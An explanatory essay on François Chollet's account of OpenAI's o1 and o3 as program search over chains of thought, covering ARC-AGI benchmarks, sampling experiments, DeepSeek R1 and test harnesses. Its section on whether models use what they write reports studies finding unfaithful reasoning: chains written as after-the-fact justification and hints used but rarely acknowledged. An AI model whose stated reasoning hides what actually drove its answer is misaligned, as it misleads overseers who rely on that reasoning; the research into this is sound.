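# François Chollet on OpenAI's o1 and Reasoning Models as Program Search

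## How Chollet described language models before o1

François Chollet is an AI researcher who created Keras, a popular deep learning library, and ARC-AGI, a benchmark of small grid puzzles that he released in 2019. He worked at Google for nine years and left in late 2024 to start his own AI company. He has long argued that making language models bigger will not by itself produce general intelligence.

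A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well, to write a long chain of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering. Longer chains take more computation. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses on a problem after training, whether for longer chains or for more attempts.

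By the end of 2024 Chollet was describing reasoning models like o1 as searching over programs, with the chain of thought as the program. This description is easier to understand alongside what he had already said about ordinary language models, mostly in a 2019 paper, a 2023 essay and two public appearances in 2024. The later appearance, a talk in October, came after o1's release, but in his own part of it Chollet mentioned o1 only for its score, and his core argument was the one he had given in an interview in June.

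### Skill and intelligence

Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does at a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills given what it knew at the start and how much it practiced. The formal definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Roughly, a system scores higher when a task is very different from anything it has practiced, and lower the more built-in knowledge and experience it needed. The measure averages over a stated scope of tasks.

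So a high score at any one thing doesn't show much, since a big enough lookup table could get it too. Chollet illustrates this in his half of *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), the published notes of the October talk, by contrasting a road network with a road-building company. The network takes you between the places it already connects, while the company can connect places that nobody had in mind when the first roads were built.

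In the June 2024 interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why this matters if training can cover nearly everything. Chollet answered that the world keeps changing. Many insects get by on behavior hard-wired in their genes because their surroundings are predictable enough, and people could do the same in a fixed world.

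Not everyone accepts the definition. In *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue with nearly the same title as Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that all of intelligence comes down to efficient skill acquisition, but grants that efficient skill acquisition is one manifestation of it. That weaker claim is enough for Chollet's account of language models, which only requires a real difference between having a solution and finding one.

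### What an ARC-AGI-1 task looks like

ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the benchmark, is meant to test whether a solver can find a rule from examples. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and must produce the output grid with every cell correct.

The *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* from ARC Prize, which runs contests on the benchmark, includes a small task on two-by-two grids, with digits standing for colors and 0 for the background. In the first example, the input has a 1 in the top left corner and the output is all 1s. In the second, a 4 in the bottom left corner becomes a grid of 4s, and in the third, a 6 in the same corner becomes a grid of 6s. The test input has an 8 in the bottom right corner, and the answer is a grid of 8s. No example contained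 an 8 or a mark in that corner, so a remembered answer doesn't help, but someone who has worked out the rule, "fill the grid with the one color that isn't background", can solve it easily.

Real tasks mostly use bigger grids and less obvious rules, but Chollet meant them to need only what he calls core knowledge, such as the understanding of objects, counting and simple geometry that he thinks a child has by the age of four. Each task is supposed to have its own rule, so that nobody can learn the rules in advance. He conceded to Patel that this was not quite true in practice, because some tasks resembled one another, and that somebody could generate millions of puzzles until a few matched the test, and train a model on them.

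*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also argues that a definition so closely tied to one class of abstraction puzzle risks measuring aptitude at those puzzles rather than anything general. *PotARCin* (2026) notes that reasoning models have come close to saturating ARC-AGI-1. But in the first half of 2024, language models that simply answered from a prompt did badly on it, and Chollet had an explanation.

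### A database of vector programs

The explanation goes back to 2023, when Chollet, in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, compared a language model to a database. He starts with word2vec, a system that Google researchers built in 2013. It turned each word into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that words which often occurred together ended up close to each other. The researchers then found that they could do arithmetic on meanings:

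vector(king) − vector(man) + vector(woman) ≈ vector(queen)

Nobody had trained the system to do this. In effect, it had learned a small function, "make this word female", as a by-product of arranging words in space. Chollet suggests that modern language models contain millions of such functions, which he calls vector programs, learned in much the same way but far more complicated. One might rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare.

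Chollet described a prompt as a query to the database. For example, in the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite" and "in the style of" act as the program key, which picks out a location in the space of programs. "Shakespeare" and the poem are the inputs, and the model's reply is the program's output.

The database of programs in Chollet's description is continuous, unlike an ordinary database. "Lyrically rephrase this text" lands close to "rewrite this poem" and fetches a program that behaves almost the same way. The model can also blend stored programs, so it can return things that nobody put in, some of them false. Chollet describes prompt engineering as a search through program space, because there is no particular reason to expect the first wording someone tries to be the best. He was therefore already using the word "search" in 2023, but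 for something the user did.

Chollet calls all this a mental model, one of several. He gives no method for finding the Shakespeare program in a network, so his account has to be judged by its predictions.

On Chollet's account, a language model should do well on familiar tasks. It has a limited number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it learned, so it can't keep each program separately and has to build new ones from pieces of old ones. This gives it some ability to generalize. With more parameters and more data, it holds more programs and scores higher on any exam that calls for programs it could have stored in advance. But it should fail when no stored program fits, however easy the problem is.

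Chollet's favorite example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so that with a shift of three, A becomes D. He told Patel in June 2024 that language models could manage shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at nine. He argued that a model with the general algorithm could handle any shift, so the models must have memorized particular cases.

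He named no model and gave no test results, so this is only a claim about the models of that time. The inference also seems a little hasty. A model that had the general procedure but carried it out unreliably might well do better on the shifts it had seen most often, and its answers would be hard to tell apart from those of a model that lacked the procedure.

Chollet also stated the conclusion in a stronger and a weaker form. In the October talk he says that a language model can't adapt to "the slightest amount of novelty", but elsewhere in the same talk he says that its knowledge generalizes "to some distance" from situations it has seen. The weaker claim is much easier to defend and fits better with his account of compression, but it needs an independent measure of that distance. Without one, one could explain away any success by deciding afterwards that the task was close to situations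 the model had seen.

Patel complained that whenever models cope with something new, Chollet calls it interpolation. Chollet's best reply was the ARC benchmark, since people find its puzzles easy and memory is not supposed to help. He also said that if a language model solved 80 percent of ARC, and its makers had not trained it to anticipate the test set, the field would "quite possibly" be on track for general intelligence.

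### Is reading the prompt a kind of learning?

Most of the serious disagreement in 2024 was about in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. Patel cited a case in which Google researchers gave Gemini 1.5 a dictionary and a grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers. The model could then translate into the language, even though it was not in the training data. Patel suggested that this showed the model had learned something new.

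Chollet replied that if models could learn this way, they would do well on ARC, where each puzzle is simple and needs hardly any knowledge. He also assumed that the model had produced the translation by finding a suitable template in its enormous training data and reusing it. The first reply is stronger because anybody can check it. The second is a guess, and it's hard to think of a result that would have counted against it.

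Later that month Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, took up the first reply. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's training, write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, and selected among them by whether they reproduced the examples. This solved half of a sample of public tasks. He then set out three claims that cannot all be true:

- Getting a modest score on ARC takes at least a little learning on the spot.
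- Picking a winner from a few thousand candidate programs doesn't count as learning.
- Current language models never learn on the spot.

Greenblatt gives up the last one. He argues that a few thousand random Python programs would solve nothing, so the model's guesses must already be close to the right program after it has read three examples.

Chollet could give up the second claim instead. On his view, the network proposes candidates, and testing them against the examples is essential to how a system arrives at a new solution. That position is consistent, but the candidates plainly depended on the examples, so it seems a stretch to say that no learning of any kind went into them. Greenblatt doesn't claim much more than that some learning took place. He rates GPT-4o's learning within a prompt as far less competent than a person's, and he allows that the argument would fail if much of the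 score came from puzzles in the training data, though he thinks this very unlikely.

Chollet did see real adaptation in one sort of language model. Jack Cole, an ARC contestant, retrained a small model on each puzzle's examples before using it to produce an answer. Chollet told Patel that this was effectively program synthesis, because it assembled the model's stored building blocks into something that fit the task. He placed it at one end of a spectrum, with millions of building blocks and very shallow recombination. He placed systems with a hundred or two hundred building blocks and very deep recombination at the other end. He expected the best results from systems between the two.

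### Two kinds of abstraction, and searching for programs

In the October talk, Knoop and Chollet use Chollet's theory of abstraction to explain why not to just keep training until the shallow end is good enough. Abstracting means comparing several things, dropping the details that don't matter and keeping what they share. Chollet holds that there are exactly two ways to do it.

Value-centric abstraction measures how far apart things are on a continuous scale and merges the near ones into a prototype. This is how people recognize a chair they have never seen before. Program-centric abstraction compares structures to find exact matches. Programmers do this when they notice that two scripts perform the same steps on different data and write one function to replace both.

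Chollet compares the two kinds of abstraction, value-centric and program-centric, to fast intuition and slow, explicit reasoning, though he calls this a metaphor. He thinks transformers, the networks behind language models, are excellent at the value-centric kind and poorly suited to the program-centric kind. The difference might matter for tasks like arithmetic, where an approximate answer is useless, even though approximation is good enough for recognizing a chair. He asserts more than he argues that there are only two kinds and that all thought is a mixture of them.

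He wanted discrete program search for the program-centric kind. The search starts with a domain-specific language, a small set of operators made for one sort of problem, such as "rotate", "mirror" and "recolor" for grid puzzles. It combines operators into a candidate program, runs it on the example inputs, and discards it if any output is wrong. On the two-by-two task above, a program that finds the non-background color and fills the grid with it would pass all three examples. Three examples are enough for this method, while a network learning the same rule from scratch would need a great many. When Chollet launched the first ARC contest in 2020, he predicted that the winning entries would use program synthesis, and by his account they all did.

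The trouble is the number of candidates. Suppose the language has 50 operators and the solution is a chain of five of them, where any operator can go in any position. The number of possible programs is

50⁵ = 312,500,000

A sixth step brings it to more than 15 billion. This is combinatorial explosion, and faster computers only push it back by a step or two. Now suppose that something can look at the puzzle and the program so far, and narrow the 50 options at each step down to three. Then there are

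3⁵ = 243

programs to try, fewer by a factor of about 1.3 million. The saving has a price, because the guide may throw away the operator that was needed. If it keeps the right one nine times out of ten at each step, the full solution survives only about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

### The proposal: let a network guide the search

Chollet proposed deep learning-guided program search, which uses neural networks to guide the search. As he described it to Patel, the outer structure of the system is a search over discrete programs. One network suggests the most likely next step, and another evaluates the partial program to determine whether to continue or backtrack. The explicit search does the reasoning, while the networks supply the intuition needed to keep the amount of computation manageable. In December 2024 he applied the same phrase to OpenAI's o3, in a passage that the developer Simon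 Willison quoted on his weblog, and he also came to see o1 as an example of this approach.

One of Chollet's two analogies for how this works is a chess player, who calculates move by move, but only for a couple of options that look promising from experience. Without that intuition, there would be far too much to calculate.

The other analogy is a map of the Paris metro. The stations and the links between them form a discrete network, and finding a route by trying every sequence of links would take far too long. But on a flat map of the stations, distance and direction show roughly which way to go. Knoop and Chollet suggest that deep learning could produce a similar map of possible grids or programs. The map is only an approximate guide, because two stations can be next to each other with no line between them, so someone still has to check the connections.

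In June 2024 Chollet thought that building such a system was "the very hard and unobvious part" of reaching general intelligence. Patel told him that his own, more optimistic friends expected to get there within a couple of years by using reinforcement learning to reward a language model for reasoning that ended in correct answers. Chollet called that an empirical question, and OpenAI released o1 three months later.

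## What it means to say that o1 searches over programs

Chollet gave the fullest version of the claim in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a 20 December post about a test of o3, the successor to o1. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) identifies him as the author. Chollet was writing mainly about o3, but he meant his explanation to cover the whole o series and to account for why o1 had done so much better than GPT-4o.

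On his view, ordinary language models had plenty of vector programs but couldn't recombine them into a new program for a new task, and the o series fixed that. His account of how has four parts:

1. A chain of thought is a program. It describes, in ordinary language, the steps that would solve the task.
2. The language model executes the program, by reading those steps and producing what they call for.
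3. At test time, the system searches among many possible chains.
4. An evaluator, which Chollet presumed to be another model, judges the candidates and guides the search.

The two-by-two puzzle from the ARC guide, in which one colored cell fills the whole grid, can illustrate this. The colored cell happens to be in the left column in all three examples, but the 8 in the test grid is in the bottom right corner.

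A model that answers directly has to get from the examples to the output grid in one step. Its answer is right if the stored program it fetches amounts to "fill the grid with the marked color", but if the program is wrong, there is no later step for detecting the mistake.

A model that writes a chain might start with "the color in the top left corner fills the grid". This works for the first example but fails for the second, where that corner is empty. The next candidate, "the color in the left column fills the grid", fits all three examples, but the test grid has nothing in its left column. A third, "whichever color is present fills the grid", fits the examples and gives a grid of 8s for the test. The three sentences are the programs, and working out what each does to a grid is execution. Moving from one to the next is search, and the evaluator is whatever rejects the first two. All three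 attempts could appear in one long chain or be split across three separate chains.

### How the wording developed

The wording developed over about three months, and not all of it is Chollet's. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) was published without a byline on 13 September, the day after OpenAI released o1. ARC Prize argued that a model limited to a single pass can only reapply memorized programs, while one that generates chains, "or programs", for each task can combine pieces it has learned. It speculated that o1 applied some kind of search or backtracking to its reasoning at test time. ARC Prize concluded that o1 had moved from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning, but would still struggle with problems that needed entirely new reasoning.

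Mike Knoop, who launched ARC Prize with Chollet, told the audience at their October talk that o1 gets extra time to "search and backtrack" over its chain of thought, this time without the caveat. Chollet didn't describe o1 that way in his half of the talk.

Chollet discussed o1 in an interview at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in December. The episode came out on 9 January 2025, and Metacast's *Francois Chollet* (2025) lists a chapter titled "o1's Natural Language Program Generation and Test-Time Compute Scaling". The title is weak evidence of anyone's exact words, but it ties the idea to o1 by name. According to the same listing, Chollet already knew o3's result but wasn't allowed to mention it.

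In the December post, Chollet marked several parts of his account as guesses. He wrote that outsiders could "only speculate" about how o3 worked in detail, that its search was "perhaps not too dissimilar" to AlphaZero's tree search, and that an evaluator model "presumably" guided it. In the conclusion, he stated without hedging that o3 works by a form of natural language program search, though he had offered no direct evidence about the mechanism in between. He inferred it from the results. Ordinary models had failed on these puzzles, so he reasoned that something had to be recombining knowledge at test time, and that a search over chains of thought would explain both the score and the enormous amount of computation.

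### Three things that "search" can mean

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, used Monte Carlo tree search. In this method, an algorithm outside the neural network keeps a tree of possible continuations. It repeatedly picks a promising branch, extends it, gets an estimate of how good the new position is, and uses that estimate to decide where to look next. In a version for language, the branches would be partial chains of thought, and the algorithm could drop one and return to an earlier fork.

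Independent sampling is much simpler. The model answers the same prompt many times, and no attempt affects any other. A vote or a scoring model then picks an answer.

Backtracking can also happen within a single chain. The model writes an attempt, writes that something is wrong, and tries another approach. This needs no outside algorithm, and the failed attempt stays in the text, where it can still influence what the model writes next.

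Chollet's comparison with AlphaZero suggests tree search. He explained o3's cost by saying that it had to explore a huge number of paths and sometimes backtrack, which would fit all three.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI showed a few examples of o1's chains, hid the rest from users, and gave only a general description of the model's training. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, credits reinforcement learning with teaching the model to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one isn't working, which is backtracking within a chain.

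OpenAI also published results on the 2024 AIME, a difficult math exam for American high school students, that help separate the effect of one chain from the effect of many. GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent of the problems with one sample each and 13.4 percent by majority vote over 64 samples. o1 solved 74.4 percent with one sample, 83.3 percent by the same kind of vote, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. The scoring function, an evaluator, clearly helped, but it ranked samples that o1 had already produced. Most of o1's advantage over GPT-4o appeared with a single sample.

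A "single sample" could in principle be the end product of a hidden tree search. Members of the o1 team described something simpler in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman remembered reading chains of thought in which the model got stuck, wrote that this was wrong and took a step back. He hadn't expected that from a model that just predicts one token (word fragment) after another. Brown said that the team had discussed how to produce such behavior and then, as a baseline, tried letting the model think for longer. Backtracking and self-correction followed "almost emergently".

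Brown also contrasted o1 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. He said AlphaGo's Monte Carlo tree search suited Go but didn't work in poker, while o1's way of thinking for longer was general. He didn't entirely rule out tree search, and the team clearly couldn't discuss everything, but they didn't mention an external search algorithm when they described how o1 works.

### Two outside guesses

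Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued against the view that o1 uses test-time search earlier that December, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). He had previously guessed that o1 searched one step ahead and used a verifier on each step, but now argued that one could build a model like o1 without the search or the verifier.

The most suggestive evidence for search was an OpenAI chart in which o1's accuracy rises steadily as test-time compute grows exponentially. ARC Prize had noted that Greenblatt's search over Python programs produced the same kind of curve. Lambert pointed out that OpenAI could have drawn its chart without any search, by sampling many answers to each problem, grouping them by length and scoring each group. He thinks the search happens during training, when reinforcement learning tries many outputs and strengthens the ones that earn a reward,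 and that o1 produces only one long chain of thought at test time.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati leaned the other way. In an appendix to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), his group imagines o1 as a generalized AlphaGo whose moves are pieces of reasoning. The system would learn in training how valuable each move tends to be, and at test time it might refine those estimates for the given prompt. The group calls this speculation and says it doesn't know what mechanism o1 uses. It adds that the count of o1's reasoning tokens may include only the chain the system finally picked, and not the work it discarded.

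Kambhampati was still comparing o1 to AlphaGo in an interview released in January 2025, according to the summary in Metacast's *Subbarao Kambhampati* (2025). But the summary concerns reinforcement learning, and a system can use reinforcement learning, as AlphaGo did, without running a tree search when it answers.

### What DeepSeek managed without tree search

That same month the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek had an existing language model write 16 answers to each question. The company rewarded answers for a correct final result and for following a simple format, and didn't score the steps in between.

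R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and voting over several samples brought it to 86.7 percent. Its answers also grew much longer. It began to check its work and explore alternatives within a single response, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

DeepSeek had also tried Monte Carlo tree search. It broke answers into steps and chose among the steps with a value model, a network that estimates how promising a partial answer is. But text can continue in far more ways than a game of chess, so DeepSeek limited how far each branch could expand, and the search could then get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best. It was also hard to train a value model to judge individual steps. DeepSeek found that tree search could improve answers at test time if it had a ready-made value model,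 but it couldn't use the search to improve the model round after round.

DeepSeek was right to warn that its own failures didn't prove the approach couldn't work. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes adding tree search to the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which then set a record on math benchmarks for models of its size.

R1 reached about the same score as o1 on the same exam without a tree search. This doesn't show how o1 works, but it means that o1's results are no longer much evidence that o1 used one. R1 also weakens Chollet's remark that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything", because DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training an existing model further, without changing its architecture. The remark might still hold if "architecture" includes the training method and how the model uses its time before answering, but that is much broader than the word's usual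 meaning.

### What o3's extra computation paid for

The o3 test gives a more direct look at the third part of Chollet's claim, because ARC Prize published the number of samples and tokens. At OpenAI's direction, it tested o3 with 6 samples per task and with 1,024. It used 400 public tasks and a "semi-private" set of 100 tasks that it doesn't publish. Dividing the total number of tokens by the number of tasks and samples gives the average length of a sample. For the semi-private set with 6 samples, this is

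33,500,000 ÷ (100 × 6) ≈ 56,000

| Task set | Samples per task | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 33.5 million | about 56,000 |
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | about 56,000 |
| Public (400 tasks) | 6 | 111 million | about 46,000 |
| Public (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | about 23,000 |

With the larger budget, o3 generated more samples, but the samples did not get longer. On the public set they were half as long, and Chollet doesn't explain why. o3 used about 57 million tokens per semi-private task at this budget. Chollet attributed totals of that size to the many paths the search had to explore, but the total is so large mainly because o3 attempted each task 1,024 times.

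The averages don't show what happened inside a sample. Each sample could have been one long chain with room for backtracking, since DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens per answer. It could also have been several branches of a tree added together, and the doubt Kambhampati's group raised about uncounted work applies here too. Chollet also doesn't explain how OpenAI got from 1,024 samples to a submitted answer. If OpenAI took a vote, this stage didn't need an evaluator model.

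### Does the model carry out what it writes?

The second part of Chollet's account requires the chain to affect the answer. If a model settles on an answer and then writes a chain to justify it, the chain isn't a program in any useful sense. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) cites a growing body of work in which ordinary language models often appear to do this.

Reading the chain won't show whether the model used it to reach the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a chain with every step correct could be real step-by-step reasoning or an explanation added afterwards. The paper defines a stricter test, which is to change a written step so that it no longer matches the question. The answer then depends only on the written step if the model is reasoning perfectly step by step, and only on the question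 if it is skipping the step. Chollet's account requires the answer to depend on both, because a program takes an input, and the model has to look back at the test grid to apply the rule it has written.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a test of this kind on small open models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. An ordinary computer would run the corrupted program and return a wrong result. Google's Gemma-2-9B answered wrongly in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school math problems, 22.3 percent on multiple-choice knowledge questions, and 40.9 percent on a set of harder reasoning tasks. On the math problems, it usually reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

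The corruptions were altered numbers in the math problems and misleading sentences in the other questions, so Jia and Mu also altered numbers in harder, multistep arithmetic. There the error carried through to the answer 64.5 percent of the time, about 16 times as often as on the easy problems. The task's difficulty for the model accounted for nearly all of the variation they could explain.

Gemma's answers therefore seem to depend on its chain of thought only when it can't solve the problem without one. ARC puzzles were hard for the models of 2024, which suggests that their chains affected their answers on those puzzles, but Jia and Mu didn't test ARC puzzles or any model close to o3 in ability.

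The results for reasoning models are harder to interpret. Jia and Mu included a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and it was generally less likely to follow a corrupted step. It may have corrected the step in writing, for example with "wait, the problem says 3, not 7." In that case it departed from its program, but it used the written text to do so, and the correction became part of the text that guided the rest. It may instead have returned to the right answer silently, which would suggest that it didn't need the corrupted step.

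Jia and Mu couldn't separate these cases reliably. They had another AI model sort the results, and the share of Gemma's recoveries it labeled silent ranged from 4 to 89 percent depending on its instructions. Two human annotators often labeled a recovery silent when the AI judge had labeled it an explicit correction.

Any tampering with a model's chain can also bias the estimate, because the model may detect the change and compensate. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own method, which removes steps. The same paper finds that models of equal size can differ in how much they use their chains, so a result for one small model may not hold for another.

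A chain of thought can affect the answer and still be incomplete. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the comparison used only one kind of misleading hint. Jia and Mu cite another study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint acknowledged it less than 20 percent of the time. When they didn't acknowledge it, the written program left out something that helped determine the answer.

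### The claim without tree search

A good part of Chollet's claim holds even without a tree search or a separate evaluator model. A reasoning model writes rules and intermediate results for the task, and on hard tasks these can change the answer. It can replace one rule with another within the same chain of thought, and anyone with a large enough budget can run it a thousand times and choose among the results. DeepSeek itself describes what it trained as "in-context search". These abilities are enough to support Chollet's point about recombination, because a model that applies one stored program to the output of another can carry out a procedure that it never stored as a whole.

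R1 is weaker support for guided program search as Chollet had proposed it. In June 2024 he described a discrete search as the outer structure, with neural networks guiding it. In R1, a single network generates, checks and revises its reasoning in the text it writes. Chollet called o3's performance "a clear confirmation" of intuition-guided search over programs, but that claim relied on a mechanism he had introduced as speculation in the same post.

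The weaker claim also makes o1 less distinctive. If trying one approach and then another counts as search, an older model prompted to think step by step could search too, though not very well. On the AIME, voting over 64 samples raised GPT-4o's score by about four percentage points, while o1 scored 65 points higher than GPT-4o when each had one sample. Saying that both models search leaves most of that gap unexplained. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning made o1 much better at choosing what to write next.

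## Programs in words compared with programs in code

A chain of thought is an odd kind of program because only a language model can run it. In ARC Prize's o3 post, Chollet listed two resulting differences between o3 and the program search he had been recommending. First, nobody can run a program written in words directly on the task, so another model has to judge it, and that model may judge badly when the material is unfamiliar. Second, o3 couldn't teach itself to write and judge such programs the way AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself. Chollet wrote that o3 relied on chains of thought that human experts had written and labeled.

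### Two thousand programs per puzzle

A program written in code can be checked directly by running it. In a 2024 experiment, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 task, giving it the grids as images and text along with some worked examples. Ordinary software then compared each program's results with the known outputs, so nobody had to judge whether the rule sounded right.

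With 2,048 programs per task, this method scored 43 percent on ARC Prize's public leaderboard. GPT-4o scored 9 percent on the public tasks and 5 percent on the semi-private ones when it answered directly. Greenblatt himself reached 50 percent by using about 8,000 programs per task, better prompts and a step in which GPT-4o repaired faulty code.

Accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each doubling of the number of programs. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70 percent would take around two million programs per task, which is ten doublings from 2,048. ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark would take over 100 million and ruled the method out as impractical.

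The similar curve on OpenAI's chart for o1 doesn't show that o1 checked its work this way. ARC Prize pointed out that brute-force searches produce such curves too, and that brute force without any AI could solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1.

### What passing the examples proves

A program that passes Greenblatt's check produces the correct outputs for the examples but may produce the wrong output for the test, as with the left-column rule in the two-by-two puzzle.

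Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained a small language model to write Python programs for ARC puzzles. About 9 percent of the programs that fit a puzzle's examples gave a wrong answer on the test. Roughly half of these false positives came from puzzles where most of the programs that fit the examples gave the right answer, so a majority vote would have removed them.

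### Some puzzles suit code and some don't

Li and colleagues also compared writing programs with predicting the answer directly. They started with between 100 and 160 hand-written solutions and used language models to remix them into as many as 400,000 new puzzles. They then trained two versions of the same model on these puzzles, one to write a program and the other to produce the output grid directly.

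The two versions scored about the same in the first experiments, but they mostly solved different puzzles. The same pattern appeared when the researchers retrained the models from different random starting points, so it wasn't just luck. Programs were better for counting, exact computation and combining several ideas, while direct prediction was better for perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

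In the largest version, the program writer solved 38 percent of the public validation puzzles with 20,000 attempts at each. The direct predictor solved 43 percent with some extra training on each puzzle's examples. A combined system used a program if it found one that fit the examples, and otherwise used direct prediction. It solved 56.75 percent, close to the average person's 60.2 percent. The two methods could be combined this way because checking programs against the examples showed when program writing had failed. Direct prediction always gives an answer, with no comparable sign of failure.

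Program writing also needed a lot of compute. A version that used less compute, with a few hundred programs per puzzle, solved 4 percent of the private test, compared with 18 percent for direct prediction.

These results fit Chollet's division between value-centric and program-centric abstraction fairly well. They also point to an advantage of writing programs in words that he didn't mention. "Keep the shape that looks most like a cross" is easy to write in English but awkward to write in Python, and a language model can make the fuzzy judgment as it carries out the rule. Li and colleagues thought that future systems should write programs whose basic operations are themselves neural, which is similar to a chain of thought. But they didn't test chains of thought, because their direct predictor answered without reasoning first.

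### Checking a rule written in English

An English rule can also be tested against the examples. A language model can apply the rule to each example input, and ordinary software can compare the resulting grid with the known output. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest entry by Jeremy Berman that evolves programs in natural language. The entry generates many candidates, tests them and refines them until one gives the right answer for every example pair.

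A Python program applies a rule the same way every time, but a model can make mistakes when it follows a rule written in English. If it applies a correct rule properly nine times out of ten, the rule passes three examples only about 73 percent of the time (0.9³), and there is still a 10 percent chance of a mistake on the test grid.

A wrong rule might also pass if the model guesses the expected output instead of following the rule. This seems like a real risk, since Jia and Mu's models often reached the right answer despite a corrupted step. Still, a noisy check against known outputs is much better than asking a second model whether a rule looks plausible. Chollet's point about grounding is right if it means that checking is less reliable for programs in words, but too strong if it means that such programs can't be checked at all.

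### Games as a test of checking

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with simple games. The player sees a colored grid and chooses from up to seven actions, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players. The player gets no worked examples, but each action serves as one because the player sees the grid before and after it.

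In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness around this idea. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can run during a test. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness replays the whole history through the program and lists every wrong prediction so that the model can revise the program. The model can also search for a plan inside the program without using up real actions. The harness then carries out the plan one action at a time and stops when a prediction fails.

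Schema scored between 86.1 and 99.2 percent on the 25 public games, depending on the model and its settings. The same models scored between 45.4 and 62.3 percent in their makers' coding harnesses, which also let them run code. To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games:

| Version of Schema | Score (percent) |
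|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| Prose description instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No replay of the history | 62.3 |
| No search inside the program | 59.2 |
| No stopping at a failed prediction | 52.4 |

In one game without the replay, the model changed its program to fit the current level better, and the program's agreement with the full history fell from 97.7 to 65.2 percent. A direct check should catch this sort of mistake. The comparison with prose also supports Chollet's view, but it doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because software can't search a prose description for a plan either.

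Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated some of these effects. All of his agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and could use Python. The simplest had to keep a written description of the game. Another also had to maintain a program that modeled the game. The most elaborate had to simplify its program regularly and replay it against the history, with templates and checking tools to help. Their scores on the same 25 games were:

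| OpenAI model and reasoning effort | Description | Description and program | Program with simplification and replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not tested | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not tested | 98.8 |

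Requiring the model to maintain a program lowered the score in three of the four settings where Rodionov tested it. The version with replay scored highest every time, which suggests that code helps mainly when something checks it. But that version also had the extra tools, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it used about three times as many price-weighted tokens as the version with a written description. Rodionov ran each game only once per setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public, so its training data may have included them.

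At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level even with only the written description, though it could still write throwaway scripts. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the same model at the same effort scored 62.3 percent in plain Codex. Rodionov's prompts and other changes to the setup may therefore have provided much of the benefit that Schema's programs did.

Replay has the same weakness as Greenblatt's check. As Rodionov notes, a program that reproduces everything seen so far may still be wrong about a new situation.

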